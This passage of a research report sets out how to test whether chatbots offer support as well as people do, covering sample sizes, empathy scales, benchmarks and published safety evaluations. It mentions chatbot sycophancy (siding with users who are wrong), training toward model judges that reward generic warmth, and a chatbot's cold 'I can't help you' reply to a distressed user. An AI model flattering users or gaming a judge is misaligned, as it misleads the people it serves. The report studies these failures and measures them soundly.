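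Trained raters who do not know the source should score sympathy and endorsement separately, because lay raters often overlook endorsement. The test set needs cases in which the user is right as well as cases in which the user is wrong. Otherwise, a chatbot that contradicted everyone would get full marks. With 100 cases of each kind, a chatbot that always took the user's side would score 50% overall, which would hide the fact that it failed all 100 cases in which the user was wrong.

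Some users resist support even when nobody is in the wrong. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark from the company Hippocratic AI and three universities, includes 20 dialogues in which the person seeking support is angry, sceptical or unwilling to accept help. Human writers more often named the tension or set a boundary, while models tended to repeat reassurance and problem-solving. Leading models that had beaten the average human writer on ordinary dialogues only matched that writer on these. But with 20 dialogues, a 50% success rate has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so measuring this weakness requires a larger set.

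The company should exclude people in serious distress from random assignment. It should screen for suicidal thoughts and other immediate dangers at the start and offer anyone at risk trained help. Because a participant may also become distressed or reveal a danger later, a clinician needs to be on call during every conversation, with written rules for when to step in, tell the participant whether a person or an AI has been replying, and connect them to a crisis service. The same rules apply when a person writes the replies, since a well-meaning supporter can also miss a warning sign.

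When a clinician steps in to protect a participant, the team can't see how the chatbot would have done alone, as in the supervised studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed. To address this, the team can save the reply that the chatbot was about to send and score it as if it had been sent. Participants whose conversations a clinician interrupts stay in the analysis.

The chatbot's handling of emergencies needs a separate test with simulated users, whose messages clinicians write or check. If the chatbot gives no dangerous reply in *n* independent cases, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n* (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or about 1% for 300 cases.

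A safe reply can also fail as support. One participant in Suh and colleagues' study described guilt and heartbreak over suing a sister. The chatbot said it could not provide the help needed and recommended talking to a mental health professional or a trusted person. The participant understood the recommendation but described the exchange as "a 'cry out' for help met with 'I can't help you'". Raters should therefore give one score for whether a reply recognises the danger and gives the right referral, and another for whether it stays warm and keeps the person talking.

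### How many people to recruit

For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

Here *d* is the true difference in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false positive, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. An exact calculation adds about one person per group. Zhao found that detecting a difference of 0.34, the label effect on general empathy in the first study by Rubin and colleagues, requires 137 people per group. A more cautious estimate of 0.30 requires 176. For 90% power, the figures rise to 183 and 235.

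Detecting an interaction in a crossed experiment takes four times as many people in total as detecting a simple difference of the same size between two groups. The interaction is the difference between two differences, so it contains the random error of four group averages instead of two. With ratings in standard deviations and *n* people in each group, its variance is 4/*n*, compared with 2/*n* for a simple difference. Each group therefore needs twice as many people, and there are twice as many groups. If the interaction is half the size of the simple difference, the total is 16 times as large.

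| Effect of interest | Two groups, total | Interaction of the same size, total | Interaction half that size, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 274 | 1,088 | 4,348 |
| 0.30 | 352 | 1,396 | 5,584 |

Real interactions may be even smaller. In the crossed experiment with medical replies, the interaction was about a third of the label effect, and detecting one that small would take 36 times as many people as detecting the label effect.

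The trial described here could put 176 people in each of the four groups that receive replies, giving it 80% power to detect a difference of 0.30 between the chatbot and the human supporters under truthful labels. Estimates of the overall source and label effects use all 704 people, so the trial could detect effects as small as about 0.21. But it would often miss an interaction smaller than 0.42. The company should publish the estimated interaction with its confidence interval and should not conclude from a non-significant result that the label affects both sources equally.

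A company that wants to call its chatbot "as supportive as a person" needs more than a study that found no difference, because a small study will usually find none even if one exists. The company first has to decide how much worse the chatbot could be and still count as equally good, then show that the confidence interval excludes its being any worse than that. If that margin is 0.20 standard deviations and the two really are equal, the study needs about 393 people per group. The Bing Chat experiment would have failed this test, because its interval under truthful labels ran from −0.34 to 0.20.

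Measuring effects on wellbeing requires the most participants because any effect a month later is likely to be small. Detecting a difference of 0.10 standard deviations requires 1,571 people per group. Measuring wellbeing at the start as well reduces this number, since much of the variation at the end was already there. If the two measurements correlate at *r*, the required number is multiplied by 1 − *r*². With a correlation of 0.6, it falls to about 1,006 per group. If the dropout rate matched that in Suh and colleagues' study, the company would have to recruit about 1,800 per group.

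Only the truthful chatbot group and the writing group need to be that large, which is convenient because neither uses human supporters. The company could decide that a benefit as small as 0.10 is not worth claiming. For a benefit of 0.20, by the same calculation, each group would need about 460 people at the start and about 250 at the end.

### Existing scales and benchmarks

No existing instrument covers everything this trial measures. The CARE scale, used in the comparison with neurologists, has the longest record. Patients rate a practitioner from 1 to 5 on ten items, including "really listening" and "showing care and compassion". *Measuring empathic, person-centred communication in primary care nurses* (Bikker, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2015) tested the scale with 774 patients who had just seen one of 17 nurses. It was highly consistent, but the average score was 45.9 out of 50 and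 48% of consultations received the maximum. If the humans compared with a chatbot scored that well, the chatbot would have very little room to score higher.

CARE also cannot separate the components of empathy. *Assessment of empathy by simulated patients* reports that CARE's developers suggest the first six items are mainly affective and the rest cognitive and behavioural. But in Bikker and colleagues' analysis, all ten items measured a single quality. None of the items is about sharing the patient's feelings. Patients marked the items on helping them take control and making a plan of action as not applicable in 15% and 20% of cases, respectively, and someone who only wanted to talk about a bad day might do so more often.

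The nurses' patients also completed a measure of enablement, which covers how able they felt to cope with their illness and their life. Enablement correlated with CARE at only 0.19, compared with 0.54 for overall satisfaction. Bikker and colleagues expected this because they regard enablement as a different quality. The weak correlation is a good reason to measure coping directly, since even a well-tested empathy score predicts it poorly.

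The Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale was designed for machines. *A Systematic and Validated Translation of the Perceived Empathy of Technology Scale* (Schmidmaier, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists its ten items. Six concern emotional responsiveness, such as "The system sympathized with me", and four concern understanding and trust. Users answer on sliders from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The wording suits a comparison of two chatbots, but a participant who believes that a person replied cannot sensibly rate "the system". Replacing "the system" with "the responder" would create a new scale that needs testing. One item is "I trusted the system", and labels can change trust more than they change other ratings, so a total score could exaggerate the label's effect on empathy.

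Schmidmaier and colleagues also tested whether the English and Chinese versions work in the same way, using 400 participants. The versions passed this test of measurement invariance, without which the same score may mean different things in two groups. English-speaking and Chinese participants rated empathic behaviour equally, but the Chinese participants rated unempathic behaviour much higher, so an unempathic chatbot would look better in that sample. A trial with human and AI labels needs the same test across labels, because people may understand "cared about me" differently when the responder is a machine.

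Rubin and colleagues' questionnaire comes closest to what is needed to test the second claim. Their participants rated replies to their own experiences for general empathy, each of its three components, and support, and reported their positive and negative emotions. The "positivity resonance" items are less suitable for measuring support because they include mutual trust and respect, and a user can feel well supported by an AI while doubting that it respects anyone. AI also wrote every reply in these studies, so the items still need testing on replies from people.

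EPITOME, a scheme from 2020, describes the text of a reply instead of the user's experience. Gueorguieva and colleagues summarise its three broad categories as emotional reactions, interpretations of what the person is going through, and explorations, which draw the person out. Coders or trained models can apply the scheme to thousands of replies, which helps explain why some get higher ratings. But finding an interpretation in a reply does not show that it was correct or that the recipient felt understood. In Liu and colleagues' conversations, models that scored similar qualities gave people higher scores for expressed understanding and chatbots higher scores for emotional reactions, while users rated people higher overall.

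Suh and colleagues extended the usual three components to seven dimensions, adding qualities such as curiosity about the user and memory of earlier conversations. The raters had the conversations themselves and knew they were talking to an AI, which suits the second claim. But the study had no human supporters. The seven ratings at the end of a conversation also had an internal consistency of 0.94, which implies an average correlation of about 0.69 between any two. Participants seem to have mostly given one overall verdict, so seven separate scores would look more precise than they are.

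The same study shows why an automated judge cannot yet replace those participants. GPT-4o read 672 of the conversations and predicted, on a five-level scale, how empathic the user had found the chatbot. It was exactly right 48.7% of the time, while always answering "very good", the most common rating, would have been right 46.7% of the time. Its predictions correlated modestly with the users' ratings (0.37), so it could detect some differences between conversations, but a newer model would have to do much better to stand in for the user.

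*HEART* is better suited to the first claim. Twelve people and 16 models wrote the next message in 300 emotional support dialogues, and judges chose between pairs of messages without knowing the source. Human judges preferred the model's message in 46.8% of comparisons and the person's in 35.8%, and the rest were ties. The dialogues have several turns, but each writer adds only one message, so the benchmark cannot show how a supporter recovers from a mistake.

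Language models also served as judges, and agreed with people on 78.7% of comparisons, almost as often as people agreed with each other (79.5%). Agreement fell to 61.3% where human judges had no clear favourite, and when models and people disagreed, the models tended to pick warm but generic replies. A developer who trained a chatbot to score well with such a judge might get more replies of that kind. Hippocratic AI's own model ranks second on the leaderboard, behind GPT-5, which is a reason for an independent group to repeat the test. The paper states that the benchmark measures how empathic replies sound, not how supported users feel.

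### What developers publish

OpenAI and Anthropic publish tests of how their models handle emotional conversations, but mostly to show that replies are safe. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT, made with more than 170 mental health experts, which led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the desired behaviour. The addendum introduces tests for emotional reliance and mental health. OpenAI uses language models to check whether replies in these tests break its policies, and compares the August and October 2025 versions.

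The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives the share of replies that followed the rules before and after:

| Topic | Before | After | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis | 27% | 92% | 89% |
| Suicide | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| Emotional dependence | 50% | 97% | 94% |

The last column, calculated from the other two, does not match the range of 65% to 80%, so the two sets of figures probably come from different tests. Outside experts also reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer problems with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on a language model's judgement. According to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*, GPT-5.2 scored higher again on internal tests of self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health.

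These results support the claim that replies break the company's rules less often, which is not in the table at the start. That matters a great deal to a user in danger. But OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* also says the company believes ChatGPT can provide "a supportive space" and guide people towards friends, family or professionals. To support that belief, OpenAI would have to ask users whether they felt supported and find out whether they contacted anyone.

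Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* covers conversations about suicide and self-harm, and sycophancy. The sycophancy tests are relevant when a good reply disagrees with the user, because empathy ratings are a poor measure of quality in those cases. In its reports on newer models, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 performed much like its predecessors on prompts about user wellbeing, and that Claude Opus 5 performed much like Opus 4.8. These results describe what the models write and do not show whether anyone's wellbeing improved.

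Developers have come closer to testing the three claims in separate research. Hippocratic AI's benchmark addresses the first. The study by Suh and colleagues, several of whom work at Microsoft, addresses part of the second. Users who knew they were talking to an AI rated GPT-4's empathy 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale when its instructions encouraged empathy. The month-long ChatGPT study run with OpenAI is relevant to the third claim because it measured loneliness and dependence, but it had no comparison group that did not use ChatGPT.

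A developer could randomly assign consenting users to one of two versions of a chatbot and survey all of them a month later. This design would need no human supporters or false labels. It would show which version left users better off, but finding out whether either version is better than no chatbot would require a third group without one.
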